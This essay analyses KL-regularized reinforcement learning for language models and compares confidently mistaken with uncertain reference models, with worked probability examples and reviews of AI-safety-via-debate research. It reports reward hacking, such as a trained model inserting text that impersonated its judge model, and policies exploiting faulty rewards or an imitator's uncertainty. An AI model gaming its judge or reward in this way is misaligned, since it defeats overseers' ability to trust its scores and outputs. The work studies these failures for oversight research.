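# Confidently mistaken and calibrated uncertain reference models as anchors in KL-regularized training

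## How a reference model anchors training, and two ways it can lack knowledge

KL-regularized training is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a language model is rewarded for its answers and penalized for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Developers use it on a chat model after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The reference model serves as an anchor that keeps the trained model close to behaviour the developers already know. Its gaps in knowledge also carry over into the training, and the penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the reference model has the relevant knowledge.

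The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a question x, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability, π(y|x), and samples its answers with those probabilities. The reward, r(x, y), is a number that scores an answer. It can come from a program that checks the answer, a reward model that imitates human preferences, or another language model acting as judge. The fixed model is the reference model, π_ref. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers most often use the instruction-tuned model from which training starts, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself.

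Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score over the training questions and the policy's answers to them. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. To calculate the divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, then summed over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In practice, the training program estimates the sum by sampling an answer from the policy, computing the probability of each of its tokens under both models, and taking the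 difference of the logarithms.

The sum weights each answer by how often the policy gives it, so an answer the policy never gives adds nothing, however much the reference favours it. An answer adds a great deal if the policy gives it often and the reference almost never does. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small one lets the reward dominate. This trade-off has an exact solution, which is the reference reweighted by reward. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*, a companion to the book, that the first work to apply this scheme to language models chose a target divergence and adjusted β to hit it. Later practice settled on a small constant β or no penalty at all.

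Developers add the penalty because reward models and judges make errors, and a policy trained hard enough learns to exploit them. The score then rises while the answers get worse, which is usually called over-optimization. The symptoms Lambert lists include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but ends in a wildly wrong result. Most such output is improbable under the reference, so the penalty discourages it. Staying close to the starting model also seems to preserve the model's existing abilities. Lambert cites an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96), though that result concerns closeness whether or not a penalty produced it.

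Several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents omit the KL penalty. One reason Lambert gives is that rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. By the same reasoning, the case for the penalty is strongest when no program can verify the answer and a fallible judge has to score it.

### A weaker judge and a stronger model

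That situation becomes acute when the judge is weaker than the policy. Scalable oversight is the general problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one approach, a game in which two agents receive the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both agents can be copies of one network.

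Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge could not have come up with these points alone but can follow each of them. The approach assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can make only quick checks and sees single answers can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If the same judge watches a debate with perfect play, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe to be far larger. They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4%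 of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit beforehand, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

Debate still trains a model to convince a judge, who may already be wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no argument that works. An anchor with the same false belief would make this worse, because the true answer would both earn less reward and incur a larger KL penalty.

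Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy, not to compute the reward. When the policy only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising even after its accuracy on held-out problems began to fall. Among other tricks, it learned to insert passages that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every answer contained them. With an opposing critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%, and stayed near the peak. The critic needed a word limit, because the judge favoured long critiques and the critic won almost every debate in preliminary runs without one.

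When the judge had to solve the held-out problems itself, it got 66.7% of them right. The policy began a little below that level and ended, with debate, eight points above it. The finished policy therefore solved a fair number of problems that the starting model, the standard choice of reference, had usually got wrong. A KL penalty towards the starting model would probably have strongly discouraged the impersonation. It would also have penalized many of the new correct solutions, because the penalty depends only on how improbable an answer is under the reference. Kenton and colleagues did not set out to measure this. They describe their algorithm as proprietary and report no KL penalty. They do expect debate to scale better than constrained optimization, which includes KL penalties, because debate uses the policy's growing ability to help the judge.

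### Does debate call for an honest anchor?

Irving and colleagues remark that debate is safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, which comes close to suggesting that training should start from an honest model and keep the policy near it. But they are uneasy about relying on this, because a system that is safe only for that reason may not recover from a sudden large lapse. They also describe how honesty could decay. Both agents learn to be honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

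The most detailed plan, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines the argument that a developer might make for the safety of an AI research agent inside a company. The debate game is supposed to make the model honest, so the argument doesn't rely on keeping the model close to an honest reference. Training starts from a pre-trained model, for example one trained only to predict the next token, which need not be honest. Training should then bring the debaters to an approximate equilibrium, where neither can do appreciably better by changing its policy and the answers should be correct in all but a small fraction of cases. After deployment, continued training on the same reward is supposed to keep the error rate down.

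A KL penalty would fit awkwardly into the safety case, because the case needs the model to reach an equilibrium of the debate game and a penalty changes that game. Where the reference model is badly wrong, the players could settle on less than their best play, which is what Buhl and colleagues want to rule out.

Relying so heavily on the equilibrium is open to question. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty as long as the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. Until that problem is solved, a developer might want an honest anchor as a second safeguard, but would have to argue for it separately, because the 2025 work on debate does not make the case for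 one.

### Honesty without knowledge

Suppose a developer had an honest reference model, one whose answers reflect its own best estimate and are not meant to mislead. That estimate could still be poor. The reference is probably an older or smaller model, or the policy's own starting point, and the training is meant to produce a policy that knows more than the reference does.

The debate literature does not always separate the two properties. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as "outputting correct answers". That suits a safety case, where a false research result can do harm whatever its origin, but it does not allow for honest mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) does. In its version of debate, one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. Its theorem gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − 5ε, for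 a small tolerance ε, if the conclusion does not depend on a small set of evidence and the debaters make only claims whose answers they know. A debater acting in good faith can still fail to meet the second condition.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous", they wrote about questions beyond a judge's ability. A model that repeats a common misconception with full confidence is neither lying nor signalling ignorance, so their sentence does not cover it.

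To distinguish a confidently mistaken model from a calibrated uncertain one, we have to compare the model's confidence with its results. A model is calibrated on a set of questions if, on average, its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with four possible answers each, giving its top answer a probability of 0.9 on 60 of them and giving every answer 0.25 on the other 40. If it is calibrated, about 54 of the 60 top answers are correct, and a random pick on each of the other 40 questions is correct about 10 times.

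Calibration permits the six remaining confident errors because it limits how common such errors are across the whole set, but not which questions they fall on. On those six questions alone, the model is 90% confident and always wrong. Calibration also doesn't imply knowledge, since a model that gave 0.25 to every answer on all 100 questions would be calibrated but useless. How close real models come to perfect calibration has to be measured.

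### Two references that do not know the answer

Suppose a model is asked the obscure question of which chemist discovered thulium. The candidates are Per Teodor Cleve, Lars Fredrik Nilson, Carl Gustaf Mosander and Jöns Jacob Berzelius, all Swedish chemists who discovered elements. The answer is Cleve. A reference model that never learned this fact might have no reason to prefer one name. It would then be an uncertain reference, with its probability spread over all four.

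Now consider why summer is warmer than winter. Many people would say that the Earth is then closer to the Sun. The true cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is in fact nearest the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. A reference that had absorbed the popular explanation would put nearly all its probability on distance and almost none on tilt. This is a confidently mistaken reference. (A large current model would very likely get both questions right. They stand in for whatever lies just past the edge of a given reference's knowledge.)

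We can compare the two kinds of ignorance using the same question, with one true answer and three false ones. The uncertain reference gives each answer a probability of 0.25. The confidently mistaken reference gives 0.997 to a misconception and 0.001 to each of the other three answers, including the true one. Both references can be honest while lacking the knowledge to answer correctly. Real references mostly fall somewhere between these two cases, and the same model can be uncertain about thulium and confidently mistaken about the seasons.

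The claim under test is that the KL penalty on a policy for moving to the correct answer is small when the reference model is uncertain and largest when the reference is confidently mistaken. The penalty would therefore be largest on the questions where a stronger model most needs to disagree with the reference.

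## What a correct departure costs under each kind of reference

A short derivation gives the exact optimal policy for KL-regularized training, the KL penalty for moving to a correct answer, and the probability of that answer after training.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

Take a single question, so that x drops out of the notation. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

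Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The product in square brackets is the reference's probability for an answer, scaled by the exponential of its reward. Over all answers these products add up to a number Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which is usually not 1. Dividing each of them by Z gives a proper probability distribution,

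π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and in terms of π* the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Lambert goes through the same steps, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a recent version of the proof. The last line also shows that any other policy's objective is lower than that of π* by exactly β times the divergence from that policy to π*, as *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

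The derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each question freely. A real network uses the same weights for every question, and training stops after a limited number of steps, so the finished policy only approaches π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes choosing a bad target from approximating a good target badly. A confidently mistaken reference makes the target itself bad, so a better optimizer would only bring the policy closer to a bad target.

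### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In their appendix, they make this literal by assuming that the reward is never positive, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that an answer meets the standard. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

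The coefficient β sets how much the reward counts as evidence. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the policy updates as if the reward were absolute truth when the KL penalty is very weak, and updates modestly when the penalty is strong.

The Bayesian reading is exact for plain text, where the only randomness is in the policy's choice of words. It is only an approximation for an agent whose tools or surroundings respond unpredictably, because, according to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, exact conditioning would also change how the surroundings behave, which no policy can do.

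On this reading, resistance to a new answer is not a defect in itself. If a model is right 997 times out of 1,000 when it is 99.7% confident, overturning one of those answers should require strong evidence. But the formula uses the reference's probability as given, whether or not the model's record justifies it.

### The four-answer example

Z cancels when we compare two answers. For a true answer t and a false answer f,

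π*(t) / π*(f) = [ π_ref(t) / π_ref(f) ] · exp( (r(t) − r(f)) / β ).

Training multiplies the reference's odds on the true answer by exp(margin/β), where the margin is how much higher the reward is for the true answer than for a false one. This factor does not depend on the reference.

Suppose the reward is always correct, giving 1 to the truth and 0 to every false answer, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the truth by exp(5), or about 148. The uncertain reference gives the truth odds of 1 to 3, which training raises to about 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98. The confidently mistaken reference gives the truth odds of 1 to 999, which training raises only to about 1 to 7. The truth ends with a probability of 0.13 and the misconception with 0.87.

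The KL penalty for departing from the reference explains the gap. When a policy puts all its probability on one answer y, its divergence from the reference is −log π_ref(y). For the true answer, this is −log 0.25 = 1.39 nats under the uncertain reference and −log 0.001 = 6.91 nats under the mistaken one. Multiplying by β gives penalties of 0.28 and 1.38 units of reward, while the true answer earns only one unit more than a false one. A policy that always gives the true answer therefore scores 0.72 under the uncertain reference, compared with 0.25 for the starting policy. Under the mistaken reference it scores −0.38, which is worse than no training.

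The best compromise under the mistaken reference also improves the objective by only about 0.03, compared with 0.48 under the uncertain reference. An optimizer that stops when progress becomes slow might stop before reaching it.

The penalty measured after training can be misleading. The finished policy has a divergence of 1.27 nats from the uncertain reference and only 0.51 from the mistaken one, because the policy trained against the mistaken reference has mostly kept the misconception. A full departure incurs the largest penalty under the mistaken reference, but the logged penalty can be lower there. A low KL on a question may therefore mean that the reference was right, or that the penalty for departing from it was too large.

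For the truth to reach a probability of one half, β must fall to the margin divided by the logarithm of the starting odds against it. With a margin of 1, that value is 0.91 under the uncertain reference and 0.145 under the mistaken one.

*SAGE* (2026) proves a general version of this for rewards that arrive only at the end of an answer. Let p be the probability that the reference earns any reward, and R the largest possible reward. Then the total variation distance between π* and the reference, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers, is at most (exp(R/β) − 1) · p. For the mistaken reference this bound is 0.147, close to the actual shift of 0.128. For the uncertain reference it is about 37, which imposes no limit because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

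The KL penalty for moving to the correct answer has no upper bound. Each tenfold fall in the reference's probability for that answer adds 2.30 nats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the probability is exactly zero, no amount of reward can recover the answer. Standard language models never assign exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is finite but can be very large. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem for single tokens, where the penalty can overwhelm the reward, and proposes a capped penalty.

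The example also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the policy's answers (reverse KL). Some methods average over the reference's answers instead (forward KL), and then a policy incurs a large penalty for abandoning what the reference says often. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the optimal probability of a correct answer for both directions. If q is the reference's probability of being correct and the margin is 1, forward KL gives

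½ · ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ).

With forward KL at β = 0.2, the truth gets a probability of 0.86 under the uncertain reference and 0.80 under the mistaken one, so most of the gap is gone. The forward KL penalty grows as the probability left on the misconception shrinks, and the remaining 0.2 is enough to keep it moderate. More generally, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly define the distribution that training aims at. The claim that correcting a mistaken reference incurs such a large penalty is therefore a claim about reverse KL, which is the common choice and the one used in the rest of the calculations.

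### An answer has many wordings

The example treats "the tilt of the Earth's axis" as one answer with one probability. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and thousands of strings express that answer, so the relevant probability is the sum over all of them.

The divergence needed for a correct answer is easy to overestimate by a wide margin. Suppose the uncertain reference spreads its 0.25 for the truth evenly over 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 0.00025. A policy that always used one of these wordings would have a divergence of 8.29 nats, more than the truth requires under the mistaken reference. A policy that was always right but kept the reference's mixture of wordings would have only the original 1.39 nats. The other 6.91 nats come from the narrower style, not from knowledge.

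*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates the two effects by splitting the full divergence into one part for the total probability of being correct, one for how that probability divides among the correct responses, and one for the incorrect responses. If the reward treats all correct responses alike, the optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among them, and the odds formula applies to their total. Real judges often prefer some phrasings to others, so the KL measured on a factual question will usually include both effects. An estimate of the required KL based on a single sampled sentence would be far too high.

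### When the judge is fallible

The margin is 1 when the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge compares answers in pairs and prefers the true answer to a false one only 60% of the time. The true answer then gets an average reward of 0.6 and a false answer 0.4, so the margin is 0.2. With β still at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the true answer by exp(1), or 2.72. Its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.48 under the uncertain reference, and from 0.001 to 0.003 under the mistaken one.

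Agreement rates that Korbak and colleagues collected from early work on human feedback suggest that 60% is not an absurd figure. Annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in the first project and 63% in a third. These rates measure agreement about which text is better, not accuracy about facts, so they can't show more than that. Even a judge who prefers the truth 77% of the time would bring the probability of the correct answer to 0.83 under the uncertain reference and only 0.015 under the mistaken one.

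A developer could restore the factor of 148 by cutting β to 0.04, but that would give the policy more room to exploit the judge's mistakes. The case for a large β gets stronger as the judge gets worse, but a large β also keeps a misconception in place.

The Bayesian reading can also mislead here, because KL-regularized training does not favour an answer more strongly as verdicts accumulate in the same proportion. A Bayesian who saw 1,000 independent verdicts split 600 to 400 in favour of one answer would be practically certain that it was the better one. In KL-regularized training, more verdicts make the estimate of the average reward more precise, but the margin stays at 0.2 and the factor at 2.72. This is reasonable if the judge's errors are systematic, because the verdicts are then not independent and carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones would. If the errors are random,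 however, the training leaves some of the evidence unused.

All this assumes that the judge scores the truth above the misconception. If it scores the misconception higher, the reward margin is negative and training lowers the odds of the truth. Suppose the misconception receives a reward of 0.6 and every other answer receives 0.4. Under the mistaken reference, the probability of the truth falls from 0.001 to about 0.0004. A policy that always repeats the misconception has a KL divergence of 0.003 nats from the reference and receives the highest available reward, so a developer watching KL divergence and reward would see healthy values while the policy gets worse.

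The uncertain reference does not prevent this, and only avoids adding to the judge's error. The probability of the true answer falls from 0.25 to 0.17 with the 60% judge, and to less than 0.01 if the judge always rewards the misconception, because departing from an uncertain reference adds the same KL divergence, 1.39 nats, whether the departure is wrong or right.

The KL penalty and the reward can correct each other when they are wrong on different questions. If the reference gives the true answer a probability of 0.997 and the judge always rewards one particular false answer, the model trained with β = 0.2 still gives the true answer a probability of 0.87. This is the reverse of the seasons example, where the penalty protected a misconception. The protection disappears if the judge and the reference learned the same popular errors from the same kind of text. That seems likely when both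 come from one family of models, and possible when the judge is a person who has read the same things.

### Two references on 100 questions

The uncertain reference has looked better so far, partly because the comparison held the question fixed. In practice, a developer chooses between whole models, and a model that often commits to an answer may also be right more often.

Two candidate reference models answer 100 questions with four possible answers each. The 60/40 reference reliably answers 60 correctly and gives every answer probability 0.25 on the other 40. The 88/12 reference is confidently right on 88 and confidently wrong on 12, putting 0.997 on one answer and 0.001 on each of the others, as before. If we sample one answer per question, the 60/40 reference gets about 70 right, because guessing on the other 40 adds about 10. The 88/12 reference gets about 88.

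The table gives the expected number of correct answers from the optimal policy when the judge is perfect (margin 1).

| | Trained from the 60/40 reference | Trained from the 88/12 reference |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70 | 88 |
| β = 1 | 79 | 88 |
| β = 0.5 | 88 | 88 |
| β = 0.2 | 99 | 90 |
| β = 0.1 | 100 | 99 |

Which reference produces the better policy depends on β. With a strong penalty, the policy stays near its reference, so the more accurate reference produces the better policy. The two are level at a β of about 0.51. At β = 0.2, the reward is strong enough to settle the uncertain reference's 40 open questions but not to overturn the mistaken reference's 12 wrong answers, so the uncertain reference produces the better policy despite being less accurate. By β = 0.1, the reward overturns nearly all the wrong answers too, and the choice of reference hardly matters.

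The formula depends only on the ratio of margin to β, so the table also covers weaker judges. The 60% judge at β = 0.2 has a ratio of 1, the same as a perfect judge at β = 1, so it gives the same result, 79 against 88. With that judge, the 88/12 reference is the better anchor despite its 12 misconceptions. This is a difficulty for the claim under test, because the penalty is most needed when the judge is fallible. The claim about the size of the KL penalty for a correct departure still holds, but it doesn't follow that a developer should always prefer the more uncertain reference.

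Answering every question correctly requires a total KL divergence of about 56 nats from the 60/40 reference, nearly all of it spread over 40 questions, and about 83 nats from the 88/12 reference, nearly all of it on 12 questions.

### The average price is the log loss

A policy that puts all its probability on the true answer to a question has a KL divergence of −log π_ref(truth) from the reference. The average of this quantity over a set of questions is the reference's log loss on the true answers, also called cross-entropy. Developers minimize the same loss when they train a model to predict the next word of a document. The log loss is 0.56 nats per question for the 60/40 reference and 0.83 for the 88/12 reference. The 88/12 reference is more accurate, but its log loss is higher because it is so confident in its few errors.

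Anyone with an answer key can therefore compute the average KL penalty for a correct departure before training starts, by adding up the reference's probability over the wordings of each true answer. But the key has to cover the kind of question on which the policy will later need to depart from the reference, and often nobody has a key for those questions.

The average also gives little information about how the penalty varies across questions. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies this difference between an average and its tail. Its coverage profile is the share of cases in which a target distribution gives a response at least N times the probability that the model gives it, so lower is better. If the target is the true answer, this is the share of questions on which the model gives the truth a probability of 1/N or less. For N = 8, it is zero for the 60/40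 reference and 12% for the 88/12 reference.

Chen and colleagues prove that this share governs how much reward is lost by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They also prove that the share can't exceed the KL divergence divided by log(N/e). For N = 1,000, the limit is 14% for the 88/12 reference, whose true share is 12%, and 9% for the 60/40 reference, whose true share is zero. A low log loss therefore limits the number of questions that need a very large departure from the reference, but two references with similar log losses can have very different numbers of them. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model's KL divergence kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

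### What calibration limits

The 88/12 reference is badly calibrated because it is 99.7% confident but right only 88% of the time. A calibrated reference with the same confidence would make 3 confident errors per 1,000 questions instead of 120. The total KL divergence per 100 questions would fall from 83 nats to about 2.4.

As a calibrated reference becomes more confident, its errors become rarer faster than the KL divergence needed to correct each one grows. Let c be its confidence in its top answer, with the rest split evenly among the other three answers. It is wrong on a fraction 1 − c of such questions, and correcting each error requires a KL divergence of log(3/(1 − c)) nats.

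| Confidence c | Errors per 1,000 questions | Price of correcting one error | Total price of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 300 | 2.30 nats | 691 nats |
| 0.9 | 100 | 3.40 nats | 340 nats |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5.70 nats | 57 nats |
| 0.997 | 3 | 6.91 nats | 21 nats |

Calibration limits the values in the second column but not those in the third. For each of the three errors in the last row, the KL penalty for moving to the correct answer is as large as in the four-answer example, and training at β = 0.2 still leaves that answer with a probability of 0.13. Calibration also doesn't determine which questions the model gets wrong, so the three errors in 1,000 could make up most of a sample of questions that many people get wrong.

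A calibrated and confident reference is a good anchor for a developer who cares about the average score. But its calibration gives little assurance about particular questions, which a developer might care about because a stronger model has discovered something that contradicts the accepted view.

### The truth has to appear in a sample

In many settings the penalty may not be the main obstacle. At β = 0.01 and a margin of 1, the penalty for the 6.91 nats is only 0.07 units of reward, and the formula gives the true answer a probability of almost 1 under either reference. With no penalty, the optimal policy chooses the answer with the highest reward regardless of the reference. But training can only reward answers that the policy produces, and the policy usually starts as a copy of the reference.

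Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a question. The probability that at least one is correct, known as pass@k (here with k = 8), is 1 − 0.75⁸ = 0.90 if the policy starts from the uncertain reference and 1 − 0.999⁸ = 0.008 if it starts from the mistaken one.

In the other 99.2% of cases, the result depends on the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common choice for reasoning models, scores each answer by how far its reward is above or below its group's average. When all eight answers are wrong and earn zero, they all equal the average, so the reward has no effect on that question. The question would have to come up about 87 times, with eight samples each time, for an even chance of sampling the truth once. This estimate is pessimistic, because all questions share the same weights and training on others might raise the truth's probability in the meantime. Still, it shows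 that removing the penalty would not by itself correct a confident error.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested which questions models could solve, given many attempts, before and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. The trained models could still solve most of the questions the base models could, and their accuracy on a single attempt rose. But they lost the ability to solve some questions, and these outnumbered the ones they newly solved. This suggests that rare correct answers often stay rare after training. The paper compared complete training recipes, so its results don't show how much of the loss came from a KL penalty and how much from limited sampling.

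Stopping training early can also keep a policy near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reached a chosen KL divergence. The penalties raised the reward model's score at a given divergence, but not the quality that the score was meant to track. A policy whose training stops early can therefore keep a misconception even with no penalty in its objective.

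One remedy is to reward the policy for succeeding at least once in several attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive the optimal policy for this pass@k reward with a KL penalty. It has the same form as π*, except that β changes from question to question:

β_eff = β / ( k (1 − p*)^(k−1) ),

where p* is the probability of a correct answer under the optimal policy itself. Where success is common, further improvement adds little to the chance of at least one success in k, and the effective penalty rises. Where success is rare, it falls.

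In the four-answer example with k = 8, a margin of 1 and β = 0.2, their formula lowers the effective β to 0.17 under the mistaken reference, which raises the final probability of the correct answer from 0.13 to 0.24. Under the uncertain reference, it raises the effective β to 1.24, and that probability falls from 0.98 to 0.43. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 0.89 with the mistaken reference and 0.99 with the uncertain one. This objective therefore narrows the gap between the two references, but partly by lowering single-attempt accuracy under the uncertain one.

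Matrenok and colleagues estimate the reference's success rate on each question by sampling from it once before training. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.001, even a rough estimate takes thousands of samples. With fewer, the estimate will usually be zero, and the question will look the same as one the reference can never answer.

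## Why an uncertain reference also permits wrong departures

An uncertain reference puts only a small KL penalty on any departure, including the wrong ones. In the four-answer example at β = 0.2, if a faulty reward favours one false answer by 1, the trained policy gives that answer with probability 0.98. With a reference confident in the true answer, the probability would be 0.13. This is a serious objection to preferring an uncertain reference, because developers add the KL penalty when they do not fully trust the reward.

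*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, starts from the same odds formula and concludes that training needs the penalty only where the reward is wrong. To find those cases, the method looks for images that rank much higher in their batch under the training reward than under two other reward models. The paper reports that penalizing only the roughly 10% of images with the largest discrepancy was enough to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. The method depends on the other reward models not sharing the training reward's mistakes.

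### Open questions go to the judge

The results for the 60/40 and 88/12 references depend heavily on which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose β is again 0.2 and the judge scores the true answer one unit above every false answer on 80 of the 100 questions, but gives that extra unit to a false answer on the other 20.

If the judge's errors are unrelated to what the reference knows, the policy trained from the uncertain 60/40 reference gets about 90 questions right, up from 70 before training. The policy trained from the 88/12 reference gets 87, down from 88.

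Now suppose all 20 of the judge's errors fall among the 40 hard questions that the 60/40 reference leaves open. The policy trained from that reference adopts the judge's verdict on open questions, so it repeats all 20 errors and gets only 80 right, the same as the judge. For the 88/12 reference, the matching case is a judge that errs on all 12 misconceptions and on 8 other questions. The policy still gets 87 right, because the reference keeps it correct on most of the 8, and it would have missed most of the 12 even with a correct judge.

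The second pattern seems more likely when the judge is a weaker model from the same family, because questions that are hard for one model in a family tend to be hard for the others.

### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can follow a faulty reward before its answers get worse. To have a known standard of quality, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. Finally, they trained the policy, a version of GPT-3, on a smaller model's scores and tracked the gold reward.

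The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the score that the policy was maximizing went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the gain is gone when log d = a/b. By this formula, a policy loses everything it gained at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak.

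A KL penalty did not improve this curve. It had an effect similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work found the same shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, under its assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction as optimization gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once.

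However, optimizing a proxy reward may not improve the true reward even at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with five possible outputs. With a proxy that overvalues two rare, bad outputs, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05. With a second proxy, which overvalues a different output, the true reward falls from the start.

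These curves average over many prompts, so they do not separate prompts on which the reference was uncertain from those on which it was confident. They also relate quality to the amount of KL divergence, which is only loosely connected to how the policy's behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

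### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The objection is easy to make against a reference that gives every answer a probability of 0.25. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends it to references that give bad behaviour only a tiny probability. The paper first circulated in October 2024 and appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025.

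The argument starts with a developer who trusts a demonstrator, such as a conscientious person, and wants to penalize a policy for doing what that person would not do. The developer does not have the person's exact probabilities, so the reference has to be a model that predicts the person's behavior from examples. Base models are predictors of this kind, trained on what people have written. But in situations it has never seen, a careful predictor spreads probability over different actions the person might take.

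Suppose an imitator has watched a demonstrator handle 10,000 conversations, all without a power cut. The imitator initially gives a weight of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the demonstrator would fall silent for good after a power cut. That hypothesis has predicted every conversation as well as the alternatives have, so its weight is still 0.001. If the hypothesis were instead that the demonstrator falls silent in 1% of all conversations, 10,000 conversations without a silence would cut its weight by a factor of about 10⁴⁴.

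If a power cut then happens, a policy can fall silent for the rest of the episode and incur a total KL divergence of 6.91 nats, nearly all of it at the start. After a few silent turns, the imitator assigns high probability to more silence, so continuing adds almost nothing. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 1.38 units of reward, which is more than the gain of 1 on a single question. But if silence earns one extra unit per turn, two turns are enough to offset the penalty.

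Nothing here requires a badly calibrated imitator. If one demonstrator in a thousand really would fall silent, then 0.001 is the right probability.

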